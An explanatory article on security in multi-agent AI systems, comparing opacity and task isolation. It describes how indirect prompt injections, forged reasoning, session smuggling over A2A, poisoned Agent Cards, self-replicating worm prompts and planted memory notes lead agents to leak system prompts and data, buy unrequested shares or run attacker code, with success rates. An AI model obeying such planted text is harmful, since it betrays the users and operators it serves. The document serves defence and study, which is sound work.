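# Opacity and task isolation as security measures in multi-agent AI systems

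## Agents, shared state and prompt injection

A multi-agent AI system divides a task among several AI agents, each built around a language model, which pass requests and results to one another. In some systems all the agents read the same history and working notes, while in others each agent sees little beyond its own part of the task. Opacity and task isolation both restrict what agents see. Opacity hides an agent's prompt, memory, tools and reasoning from the agents it works with. Task isolation gives each task its own context, memory and permissions, and blocks access to those of other tasks. Both matter for security because an attacker who gets text in front of one agent may be able to reach the others through it. However, they also prevent agents from using work that is hidden from them.

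### What an agent has in front of it

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as write text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and similar programs. Conventional software, called the runtime, waits for an event such as a user message. It then combines the agent's standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, tool descriptions and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. If the model's output requests a tool, for example to open a file, search the web or run a command, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a step limit.

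The context is all the text a model receives before it produces its next output. After a dozen rounds of the loop, it contains the operator's rules, the user's request, old notes, the model's own earlier outputs and every web page or file that a tool has returned. These texts come from sources that deserve very different degrees of trust, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes.

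Developers use labels to separate the operator's instructions, the user's turns and the output of tools in a model's input. Training teaches the model to rank the operator above the user and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions, but nothing enforces this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and data differently and a properly written query never mixes them. A language model only predicts the next token, whatever the purpose of the earlier ones. In the article's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text telling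 the model to approve the application. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent such attacks completely.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models internally track who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels (operator, user, private reasoning, answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the label affected the activations. When they ran it on a conversation in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, its scores depended almost entirely on the phrasing rather than the labels. The private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the entire conversation under the user label.

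Attackers can make an injection more effective by changing its wording. In one test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it reached 26%. Adding forged reasoning in the style of the model's own raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Rewording forged reasoning to remove the mannerisms but keep the argument cut its success from 61% to 10%. Across 1,000 attempts with more ordinary injections, success rose from 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion to 70% where it showed the most. The forgery tests used OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models do better on injection benchmarks. Still, the mechanism would explain why a model that resists familiar attacks can fail when the wording is unfamiliar.

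### A poisoned document

A firm's purchasing office might use a small multi-agent system. A document agent opens the files that suppliers send and reports what they contain. A mail agent sends email in the firm's name. An orchestrator takes requests from the purchasing manager and divides the work between these two sub-agents. The manager asks for an emailed summary of this week's quotes. One supplier wants to know what its competitors bid, so it has added an instruction to its PDF, in white text on a white background, to send copies of all the quotes to an outside address.

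This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instruction. Indirect injection takes little skill. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (2026), Howard describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed questions and another that existed only in the text that software extracts from the PDF. Both assistants remarked that the document was peculiar but solved the hidden problem anyway. Howard's experiment was harmless, but criminals have tried the same technique. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes websites,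 found by the security company Zscaler, with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

In the purchasing office, the document agent calls its file tool, which extracts all the text in the PDF, including the white text. The runtime appends this text to the context, so the model processes the prices and the hidden line together on its next pass. Even if the agent treats the hidden line as part of its job, the supplier still has nothing, because the document agent cannot send mail. The instruction and the competitors' quotes must both reach an agent that can. The document agent's report to the orchestrator could carry both, as could a note in shared memory or a file in a folder that the mail agent opens.

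### What agents can share or keep apart

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, define a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect one another through messages or by changing a shared environment. To follow an attack one has to cut a little finer. Agents can share, or keep apart, five things:

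- Context. If the three agents share one, the mail agent reads the supplier's hidden line for itself. If each has its own, it reads only what the orchestrator sends.
- Persistent memory, the stored notes that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. An instruction that gets into shared notes can take effect long after somebody has deleted the PDF.
- Tools and permissions. With one account and one set of tools for all three, the document agent could send the mail itself, and the supplier would need no second agent.
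- Messages. A designer can restrict these to a fixed form, such as a supplier's name and a price, or let the agents write to each other freely.
- The files and services around them, such as folders, calendars and databases. Two agents that never exchange a message can still affect each other if one writes a file that the other opens.

A design may separate some of these and share the rest, so the word "isolated" is vague unless one knows which are separated. In strict isolation, the most extreme case, agents exchange nothing or only fixed inputs and final results.

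People easily confuse opacity, which limits what others can find out about an agent, with task isolation, which limits what can enter its context and what it can reach. Suppose the firm rents its mail agent from another company and reaches it through the A2A protocol, a standard for messages between agents that need not reveal their workings. The mail agent is opaque because the orchestrator cannot read its prompt, memory or reasoning. But it may still send whatever the orchestrator asks it to, and the supplier can exploit that without knowing how the mail agent works. If the firm instead runs all three agents itself, with separate contexts, memories and accounts, and logs every step for its security staff, the agents are isolated from one another but completely visible to their operator. Opacity makes an attack harder to prepare, but it doesn't limit what a successful instruction can do.

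### Least privilege and the process

Computer security had versions of these ideas long before language models. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Two years earlier, Butler Lampson had posed the confinement problem of how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues connect least privilege with security engineering's long shift from cleaning up after malicious software to denying access by default. David C relays a version for language models from an online discussion, which says that while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. A document agent with a supplier's PDF in its context would then have no more power over the firm's mail than the supplier has.

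Operating systems apply the principle through processes. When several programs first had to run on one computer, engineers gave each its own environment, called a process, with memory that the other programs cannot read. Programs that work in a chain exchange results only through explicit channels, such as a temporary file. If the first program reads a protected record, the next one receives only what the first passes on.

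Pirch and colleagues map agents onto this scheme part by part. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel. Context corresponds to working memory, and files to the disk. The language model takes the place of an untrusted user. Protection should therefore hold even when an attacker fully controls the model's output, just as a kernel should still protect its own memory after a user has fallen for a phishing email.

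Their May 2026 study found no process isolation in any of the four agents it examined: OpenClaw, the security-minded IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. Tools that an agent calls in sequence share one context and leave their intermediate results there, so malicious or faulty output from one tool can influence the next call. The only separation the researchers noticed was incidental, and occurred when a runtime condensed a long context into a summary. They think a real equivalent of process isolation is feasible, and suggest giving each tool call a fresh context that holds only the data it needs, with explicit channels for input and output.

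The researchers also attacked the four agents in 16 ways. They restored a clean virtual machine before each run and used a monitor in the operating system to record whether the forbidden event occurred. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials, a standard that favors the attacker. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, and seven succeeded against IronClaw. All four agents let an attacker extract data from another user's session and sent messages to people they should not have contacted. When the researchers repeated the IronClaw attacks with two other models, most still worked, some after rewording, but the theft of another user's data failed on GPT-5.5 within their budget.

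These were single agents with many tools and several users, so the results do not carry over directly to a team. The results do suggest that dividing the purchasing job among three agents with separate contexts already gives more isolation than any of the four provides between its own tools. However, the analogy cannot supply a safe way to pass messages. Processors can mark a region of memory as data that must never run as code, but Pirch and colleagues concede that nobody has a reliable equivalent for text in a model's context. The mail agent's separate context keeps the PDF out, but the orchestrator's request still arrives as text that the mail agent's model may follow as instructions.

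### Measuring attacks, spread and cost

Comparing separated and shared designs requires three quantities. One is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, computed it from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, the attack was a fake marketing email meant to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which few real attackers can, so the researchers treat the figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

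The 8,648 successes were about 3% of all attempts in the competition, but 13% of those that contestants thought good enough to submit for judging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a rate of 8.5%, for a newer and much more resistant model, but this is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%. If attempts were independent, which they are not quite, a model that gave way 8.5% of the time on each attempt would give way at least once in 15 about 74% of the time. Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. Better models make the first step of an attack rarer, but a supplier that can send a new PDF every day can make more than 15 attempts.

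In the purchasing example, single-agent rates measure only whether the document agent accepts the hidden line. The second quantity is spread between agents, meaning how many others the attack affects and whether it reaches one that can do harm. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey published in July, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to trace this spread. They distinguish five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution (the point where a decision becomes an action), agent and agent, and system and environment. Each has a contract stating how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may pass. A violation occurs only when something crosses with more than the contract allows. They classify an attack by the first boundary it violates and count later violations as propagation.

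The supplier's line crosses the boundary between system and environment when the system treats it as an instruction. If the document agent's report then contains instructions for the orchestrator instead of only information, the attack crosses the boundary between agents. It crosses into execution when the mail is sent. Isolation might prevent the second and third failures without making the first any less frequent. An attack success rate for the document agent alone would miss this benefit, while a rate for the whole system would include it but not show where the attack stopped. Jing and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to record crossings of the first boundary, crossings of later boundaries and the resulting side effects separately. They also find that research on isolation between agents is less systematic than research on attacks by users or through outside content.

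They also want the same benchmarks to measure useful work and overhead. The third quantity, the task success rate, is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes correctly. The purchasing manager could stop the supplier for good by removing the mail agent's permission to send anything, but would then never receive the summary.

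## What an opaque interface hides and what it leaves exposed

If the purchasing office rents its mail agent from an outside vendor, neither side will want the other reading its prompts and files. Google designed the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol for such cases. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues introduced it in April 2025 in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, with the backing of more than 50 companies. Google has since donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards.

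### One delegated task

In A2A's terms, the firm's orchestrator is the client agent, which hands over a task, and the vendor's mail agent is the remote agent, which carries it out. The orchestrator first fetches the mail agent's Agent Card, a file that advertises what the agent can do and how to reach it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in version 1.0 of the card, eight of them compulsory. Some fields, such as the accepted file formats, matter only to software. Others, including the agent's name, description and list of skills, contain ordinary prose. The orchestrator's runtime puts this prose into the model's context, and the model uses it to decide whether to use the agent.

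The orchestrator then sends a message made up of parts, which can contain text, files or structured data. In one part, the orchestrator might ask the mail agent to send a summary to the purchasing manager, and in another it might include the summary. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, every message has one of two roles, "user" or "agent", and a client's messages have the user role even when the client is an agent. The role therefore doesn't show whether the manager typed a request or the orchestrator composed it after reading a supplier's PDF.

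The mail agent can answer a simple request immediately with a message. Otherwise it opens a task with an identifier and a status that the orchestrator can follow until the task succeeds, fails or stops for some other reason. A task can also pause while the mail agent waits for more input, perhaps because the manager has two email addresses. After sending the email, the mail agent returns an artifact, the protocol's term for the output of a task, such as a delivery report. A shared identifier can link several tasks and messages, so an exchange may run over many turns.

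### What opaque execution means

The orchestrator has now seen a card, some messages, a status and an artifact, but not the mail agent's prompt, notes or tools, or any other agents the vendor uses. The specification calls this "opaque execution" and lists it among its guiding principles. Agents rely on what each one advertises and what they send one another, and none has to reveal its reasoning, its plans or how its tools work. The principle allows an agent to keep its workings private but doesn't prevent it from revealing them, since a text part can hold the agent's prompt as easily as a delivery report.

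In Google's announcement, Surapaneni and colleagues gave a mainly practical reason for the design. They wanted agents from different vendors to cooperate even without shared memory, tools or context. Their separate principle on security concerned authentication and authorisation, which check who is calling and what the caller may do. The project's introduction, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, adds security and intellectual property as reasons to preserve opacity, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds data privacy.

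The intellectual property and privacy reasons for opacity are easier to accept. A vendor that has spent months refining its prompts has good cause not to share them with every customer. The security reason is also partly right. Suppose an attacker takes over the vendor's mail agent. If all agents wrote to one shared history, the compromised agent could read competitors' quotes there and add a false note for the other agents to find. Over A2A it can do neither directly, because it cannot open the orchestrator's memory or call the document agent's file tool. To get the quotes, it would have to request them.

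The specification also has access rules that do not depend on opacity. A remote agent must list only the tasks that the authenticated client may see, and it must not reveal that other clients' tasks exist. This form of task isolation is useful, given that Pirch and colleagues extracted another user's data from all four agents they attacked. It protects the firm only if the vendor's software enforces it, and the firm cannot see whether it does.

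Neither opacity nor these rules filter messages by meaning. A2A software can check that a message has the right format and comes from an authenticated sender. The receiving runtime then adds the text to its model's context, where a hostile instruction from another agent can affect the model in the same way as one from a web page.

### A malicious agent in a continuing session

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a hostile remote agent could do with this access. The researchers built a financial assistant for the user and a malicious research assistant that the financial assistant consulted over A2A. The research assistant did the work it received, but before returning the result, it used the open session to send the financial assistant further messages. Unit 42 named this technique agent session smuggling.

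In one demonstration, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and it passed the request to a research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking clarification questions. By answering them, the financial assistant gradually gave away its system instructions, its list of tools, their technical descriptions and the user's earlier conversation. In another demonstration, the research assistant's extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. Both times, the user received the expected news summary. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only that summary, but the researchers could see the rest because they used a developer interface that displays every step.

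The leak weakens the security argument because it exposed what opacity should hide. The research assistant had no access to the financial assistant's memory. It got the information by sending questions to the financial assistant, whose model had the answers in its context. An opaque interface therefore does not ensure confidentiality, which also depends on what the model can be prompted to reveal.

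Unit 42 stresses that it found no flaw in A2A itself. Any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation would allow the same attack, and the risk is lower where one administrator controls all the agents. The researchers had not seen the attack outside their own tests. They report two successful demonstrations but no success rate, so their work shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed, especially against newer models that resist injection better. However, a malicious remote agent has an advantage over a poisoned document because it can read each reply and adjust its next message.

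One defence Unit 42 proposes, "context grounding", has the client compare each incoming instruction with the user's original request and end the session if the two diverge. This might well have caught the share purchase, which had nothing to do with a news summary. It looks weaker against the clarification questions, because a good research assistant also asks what the client is interested in.

### The October reports on MCP and A2A

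Many agents that use A2A to reach other agents also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic, to reach tools and data. In October 2026, news reports described attacks that might cross from one protocol to the other. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed the same type of weakness in their MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. The five were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had reported the weakness to all five.

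The affected servers accepted a web address from an agent and contacted it without checking where it led. Anyone who could steer the agent could therefore make the server contact internal systems that are closed to outsiders. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, confirms the flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's software. Stanciuc gives its severity as 8.0 (high).

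Nothing described so far involves one agent attacking another, but Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) raises that possibility. It argues that designers secured each protocol as if it operated alone, and it presents three scenarios in which an attacker gets in through one protocol and gains powers that only another provides. Mohiuddin, under the surname Syed, described one such chain in a June draft for the internet's main standards body, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026). An agent reads a hostile instruction and uses an MCP tool on an internal service. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and deals with an outside service on its behalf.

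The five repairs are good evidence for the MCP step because they involve real software from organisations with no common owner, but they do not test the handover to a second agent. Syed describes movement between protocols as an area for further analysis, and the draft's automated scanner results come from test servers built to contain the flaws. Unit 42's experiment provides some support for the handover because one agent directed another over A2A, though in that case the remote agent misled the client.

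If the handover works as Syed describes, opacity would make it harder to notice. The second agent has reason to accept its peer's request, and it cannot inspect that peer's context to find the hostile text behind the request.

### Whether the card is true

All of this assumes that the client has already picked a remote agent, a choice it bases largely on the Agent Card. The card is itself text from an outside party. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a conference talk, warns that putting this text into the delegating agent's instructions opens a back door. Such an attack can succeed without the remote agent doing any work, because the client's model reads the card before it delegates anything.

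Version 1.0 of the protocol lets publishers cryptographically sign their cards. A signature can show who issued a card and that nobody has altered it since, which helps against impostors. As Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out, it cannot show that the card's claims are true or that its text is safe. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* likens A2A to HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, because the security of both depends on how people implement and manage the software around them. The comparison also applies to signatures, since a fraudulent shop's website can use HTTPS correctly.

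Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. That is few for a protocol that already has enterprise users and is included in the major cloud platforms, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Presumably most firms exchange cards privately. Two people read all 310 cards and classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. One card, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, included a statement that Einstein should be the top recommendation for such tools. A human would read this as advertising, but a model choosing between agents may treat it as an instruction.

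The researchers then asked nine language models to judge the same cards. Each judge had no tools or memory, so a card that hijacked it could only cause a wrong verdict. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the human readers. It caught 25 of the 28 cards they had marked suspicious or malicious, but also flagged 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the benign cards, which would make it hard to use as an automatic gate. The nine judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of 260 artificial cards, each built around one of ten types of manipulation.

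Better models will probably improve these figures, but reading a card cannot establish whether a vendor does what it says. Both the human readers and the models judged only the text. If the mail vendor promises on its card to delete all messages after delivery, the text is the same whether or not the vendor keeps that promise.

### Hidden from peers, visible to the operator

The main objection to opacity as a security measure is that the client cannot check how a hidden agent handles its data or whether the agent behaves as its card describes. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, by Zenity, a company that sells agent security, argues that the opacity that protects intellectual property also leaves security teams trusting a system they cannot inspect from the inside.

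Supporters of opacity can reply that an agent can be hidden from its peers and still be fully visible to the people who run it. The A2A specification lists tracing and monitoring among the business needs the protocol should serve, and nothing in A2A prevents an operator from recording every prompt, tool call and message. In Unit 42's tests, the financial assistant's log contained the whole smuggled exchange, including the purchase. A bank that monitored this log could have discovered the attack without knowing how the research assistant worked.

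 Where one organisation runs all the agents, the reply succeeds, because keeping them out of one another's memory costs it no oversight.

The reply is much weaker between organisations, because each side holds only its own log. Unit 42 could confirm what the research assistant had collected because it ran that agent too. A real bank would see what had left its system but not where it went next. The vendor may also pass work on to others, and the Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A does not describe what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process.

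Google's announcement illustrates the protocol with a hiring manager whose agent asks other agents to find candidates and, later, to run background checks. The employer can log that it sent an applicant's details to the checking agent, but the protocol provides no way to confirm that the agent used them only for the check. A contract could require the vendor to keep records and open them to auditors, which may be enough if the vendor is honest. But a dishonest vendor, or an intruder in its systems, could falsify the records, and the signature on an Agent Card does not authenticate them.

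### Formal opacity and open design

Computer scientists also use "opacity" for a mathematical property much stricter than A2A's. Jeremy Bryans, Maciej Koutny, Laurent Mazaré and Peter Ryan gave it a general form in *Opacity Generalised to Transition Systems* (2008). A secret fact φ is true of some runs of a system and false of others, and obs(r) is everything an observer sees of a run r. The fact is opaque if, for every run r in which φ is true, there is another run r′ in which φ is false and obs(r′) = obs(r). Whatever the observer sees is consistent with φ being false, so the observer can never establish that φ is true.

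A2A offers no such guarantee. Useful agents reveal some of their abilities by using them. For example, if the mail agent replies with the manager's actual appointments, the orchestrator can infer that the agent has access to a calendar without seeing a list of its tools.

Even the formal property would not be enough for security here, because it concerns what is possible rather than what is likely. An agent's description of its own tools never quite proves that they exist, since a language model can invent a tool it doesn't have, but an attacker can do a lot with a good guess. The property also covers only what an observer learns, so an agent could keep every secret and still buy the shares.

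The 1975 paper in which Saltzer and Schroeder set out least privilege also contains the principle of open design: a protection mechanism should depend on something small and easier to protect, such as a key or password, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. A2A follows this principle, since anyone can read its specification, but a firm that counts on attackers not knowing its agent's prompt does not. A prompt is harder to protect than a password because it is in the model's context during every conversation with a stranger, whereas the runtime can keep a password out of the context altogether.

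Secrecy can still slow an attacker down, as Dziemian and colleagues assumed when they treated their competition's success rates as an upper bound. For its share purchase, however, Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew the financial assistant's tools from public information or an earlier leak. The defence that the team rates most effective does not depend on secrecy. Before any sensitive action, the software pauses and asks the user for approval through a separate channel that the model cannot influence, so even an attacker who had read the whole prompt would still need the user to approve the trade.

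## How attacks spread through messages, shared memory and inherited context

User approval would have stopped the share purchase in Unit 42's attack, but the hostile messages would still have entered the financial assistant's context and might have spread to other agents. How widely an attack spreads doesn't determine how much harm it does. Hostile text can pass between agents in messages, through shared memory, or in the context an agent copies to a sub-agent it creates.

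### Messages

For an instruction to travel down a chain of agents, each agent has to reproduce it in its own output. Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Prompt Infection*, using self-replicating malicious prompts that a model both follows and includes in what it sends to the next agent. The systems they tested were highly susceptible even when the agents did not share all their communications. Their defence, LLM Tagging, marks text that comes from another agent, and it significantly reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the copying mechanism doesn't depend on any particular model.

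An attack can also do harm without copying itself. An orchestrator decides what to do next partly from its sub-agents' reports, and Triedman and colleagues exploited this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). Hostile web or local content led a sub-agent to pass on false coordination data, such as a misleading status report. The orchestrator then used this data to direct the rest of the system, which ended up running the attacker's code. This worked on models and frameworks that had resisted earlier kinds of attack.

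Models may also be more likely to follow malicious instructions from other agents than from documents. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) cites an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which models complied with every malicious request from a peer agent, including models that resisted the same request when it was injected directly.

The most detailed measurements of spread by message come from Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*. They ran several copies of OpenClaw that shared no files or session context and could only exchange messages in a simulated chat channel. An infected agent messages an uninfected one and asks it to add steps to its standing instructions. If the second agent agrees, it writes the steps into a file that the runtime loads at the start of every session. From then on, it carries out the attacker's task at each restart and passes the request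 to other agents it meets. The request can come as plain text, a link to a web page, or a recommendation to install a skill (an add-on package that gives an agent new abilities).

Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the victim stored the instructions, executed them after a restart and passed them on. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded. The rate was 82% for skills, 55% for plain text and 51% for web links. By model, it ranged from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax-M2.5. The attacking agent could try each victim up to three times, which raised the rate on one model from 54% to 78%. In all 90 follow-up trials, the hostile text was still in the file after five restarts.

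The researchers then let the infection run from agent to agent for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops for skills and 4.1 for web links, but only 3.0 for plain text, because each model reworded the text before sending it on. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions became vaguer. A link or a package stays the same however many agents recommend it. An orchestrator that summarises its sub-agents' reports may therefore weaken hostile text a little, but summarising gives no such protection against any links and files it forwards.

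An attack can keep spreading even when agents can't carry it out. In one defence test, Zhang and colleagues limited the agents to a short list of read-only commands, and execution of the attacker's task fell from 71% to zero. However, 75% of the agents still stored the instructions and 70% still passed them on, almost as many as before. Zhang and colleagues call agents that spread the instructions without executing them "asymptomatic carriers". All three tasks they tested needed a forbidden command, and a task that needed none, such as sending mail, could still have done damage.

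A sandbox stopped storage, execution and spread in every trial. It ran the agent's tools in a disposable container, so any change to the instruction file disappeared when the session ended. The sandbox presumably also discards changes the user wants to keep. The researchers looked for spread in a fresh conversation, so the result doesn't rule out an agent repeating the request before its current session ends. Written warnings in the instruction file were much less effective, and the attack still succeeded 37% of the time with the strictest warning. Of the public configuration files the team found on GitHub, 14 came from active deployments, and none of those 14 enabled the sandbox or the command limits.

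Limiting the number of contacts should also help. If an infected agent meets k others in each round and infects each with probability p, it causes about k × p new infections per round while most agents are still clean. Even at Kimi-K2.5's 40% infection rate, an agent with five contacts would cause about two. Zhang and colleagues projected the spread among 40,000 agents and found that infection persisted at every success rate they had measured, even if operators cleaned half the infected agents each round. With one contact per round and the same cleaning, it died out. The projection assumes that all agents are alike and mix evenly, and the team expects real outbreaks to spread more slowly than its laboratory rates suggest.

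### Shared memory

An agent that reads a false claim in a message has to be convinced during the current task, but a false claim stored in memory can resurface in a later task, where it looks like established experience. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) compares the two on teams of agents that answer benchmark questions, with one malicious agent among them. With the open-weight model Gemma4-31B, existing attacks in which the malicious agent argued for a wrong answer in the discussion succeeded at most 8.9% of the time. The paper's new attack uses a false correction, which succeeded at most 7.6% of the time when the malicious agent only raised it directly, and between 49.4% and 53.2% of the time when the agent had also planted it in the team's shared memory of earlier work.

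Most of that increase depended on a further remark linking the old record to the new question. Without the remark, the planted record succeeded 15.3% to 19.0% of the time. The attack produces wrong answers rather than dangerous actions, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because the model and the questions stay the same. It suggests that agents scrutinize their own memory much less than they scrutinize messages from other agents.

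An attack in shared memory also does not need to copy itself, because every agent that reads the store reads the original. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, gives the example of AutoGen, a framework whose group-chat mode keeps one message history for all participants, so an injection early in the conversation reaches all of them. The catalogue adds that developers often fail to divide shared stores between agents because a common store is more convenient.

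Several people may share one agent, and *MURMUR* (2025) studies attacks on such groups through other users' messages. Shared memory can also leak without any hostile instruction. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe MemLeak, a study with synthetic users in which an agent retrieved one user's entries while answering another. Dividing the store by user stopped this, as did filtering entries by owner or checking the owner of each search result. Partitioning does not prevent every attack, however, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) concerns attacks that spread between the memories of separate agents.

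Many systems start each task with an empty context. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this isolates tasks when the agent's memory persists between them. They used single agents, but any agent that reads a shared store faces the same problem. An attacker first uses ordinary conversation to get the agent to store a rule, such as a preference for a particular tool. The researchers then gave the agent harmless tasks and recorded which tools it called. Each tool had a safe and a risky version, and the agent's default policy favoured the safe one.

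With an empty or harmless memory, none of the agents departed from the default. With the malicious rule in memory, they chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of cases, even though the researchers had cleared the entire session context beforehand. The researchers also compared keeping the old conversation in the context with clearing it, in a test across different kinds of task. The attack succeeded 97.2% to 100% of the time when they kept it and 100% of the time when they cleared it. This held for GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two agent frameworks. Separate contexts therefore do little against this attack if the agents keep reading the same poisoned memory.

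Success was judged by which tool the agent chose, not by actual damage. The default prompt also told the agents to prioritize stored preferences, which must have made the attack easier, but removing that sentence lowered the success rate only to 94.4% on two models and not at all on the third. Telling the agent in the conversation that it had made a mistake didn't stop the attack either, because the agent retrieved the same rule for the next task.

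Xu and colleagues also tried keeping the developer's rules and user preferences in separate memory stores and instructing the model to ignore any preference that conflicted with a rule. On the LangChain framework, this cut the attack's success rate to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.8% for Claude, but only to 63.9% for Gemini. On LlamaIndex, the rate was 5.6% for GPT-5 mini, 58.3% for Claude and still 100% for Gemini. The results are so uneven because rules and preferences enter the same context when the agent retrieves them, and the model then has to apply the order of priority itself.

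An attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory without talking to the agent. The attacks in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) used only emails and calendar invitations. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and when the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the agent sends the message to the attacker. Across five memory designs and four models, the agents stored the false information about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. A supplier could try the same attack on the purchasing office by sending a notice that the manager's address has changed.

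Such a notice contains no obvious command, so filters that look for commands tend to miss it. When Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to look for injections, it caught 85% of the versions phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests. Judging each note by its source and potential for harm worked better. The strictest version of the researchers' defence, which checks notes when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them, brought the attacks' average success rate below 12% on three models and to 20% on the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B. The agents lost little accuracy on ordinary office tasks. However, the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and one who did could write notes to suit its checklist.

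Summaries offer some protection here too. When Xu and colleagues had a model summarise each conversation before saving it, the malicious rule survived only 61% to 64% of the time, but every rule that survived worked. In the chains of plain-text messages, the instruction faded with each retelling, whereas a note in memory needs to survive only one summary before agents can read it any number of times.

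Deleting the note afterwards may not be enough, because an agent may already have built other notes on it. Lin and colleagues' LinEra system records which sources the writer of each memory could see and, when someone deletes a source, makes everything derived from it unreadable. On ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories if the writer had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% if it had worked through four turns at a time. Writing memories from smaller pieces of conversation therefore means losing far fewer of them when cleaning a poisoned system.

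### Inherited context and permissions

Cai and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for creating a sub-agent, or child, in which it receives all of its parent's memory, a selection from it, or none. With full inheritance, the child's memory m(b) equals the parent's memory m(a) at the moment of creation. If m(a) contains a hostile instruction, so does m(b), and if the child creates further agents in the same way, the instruction reaches all of them. No one has to send or repeat the instruction, because each new agent inherits it as part of its own history.

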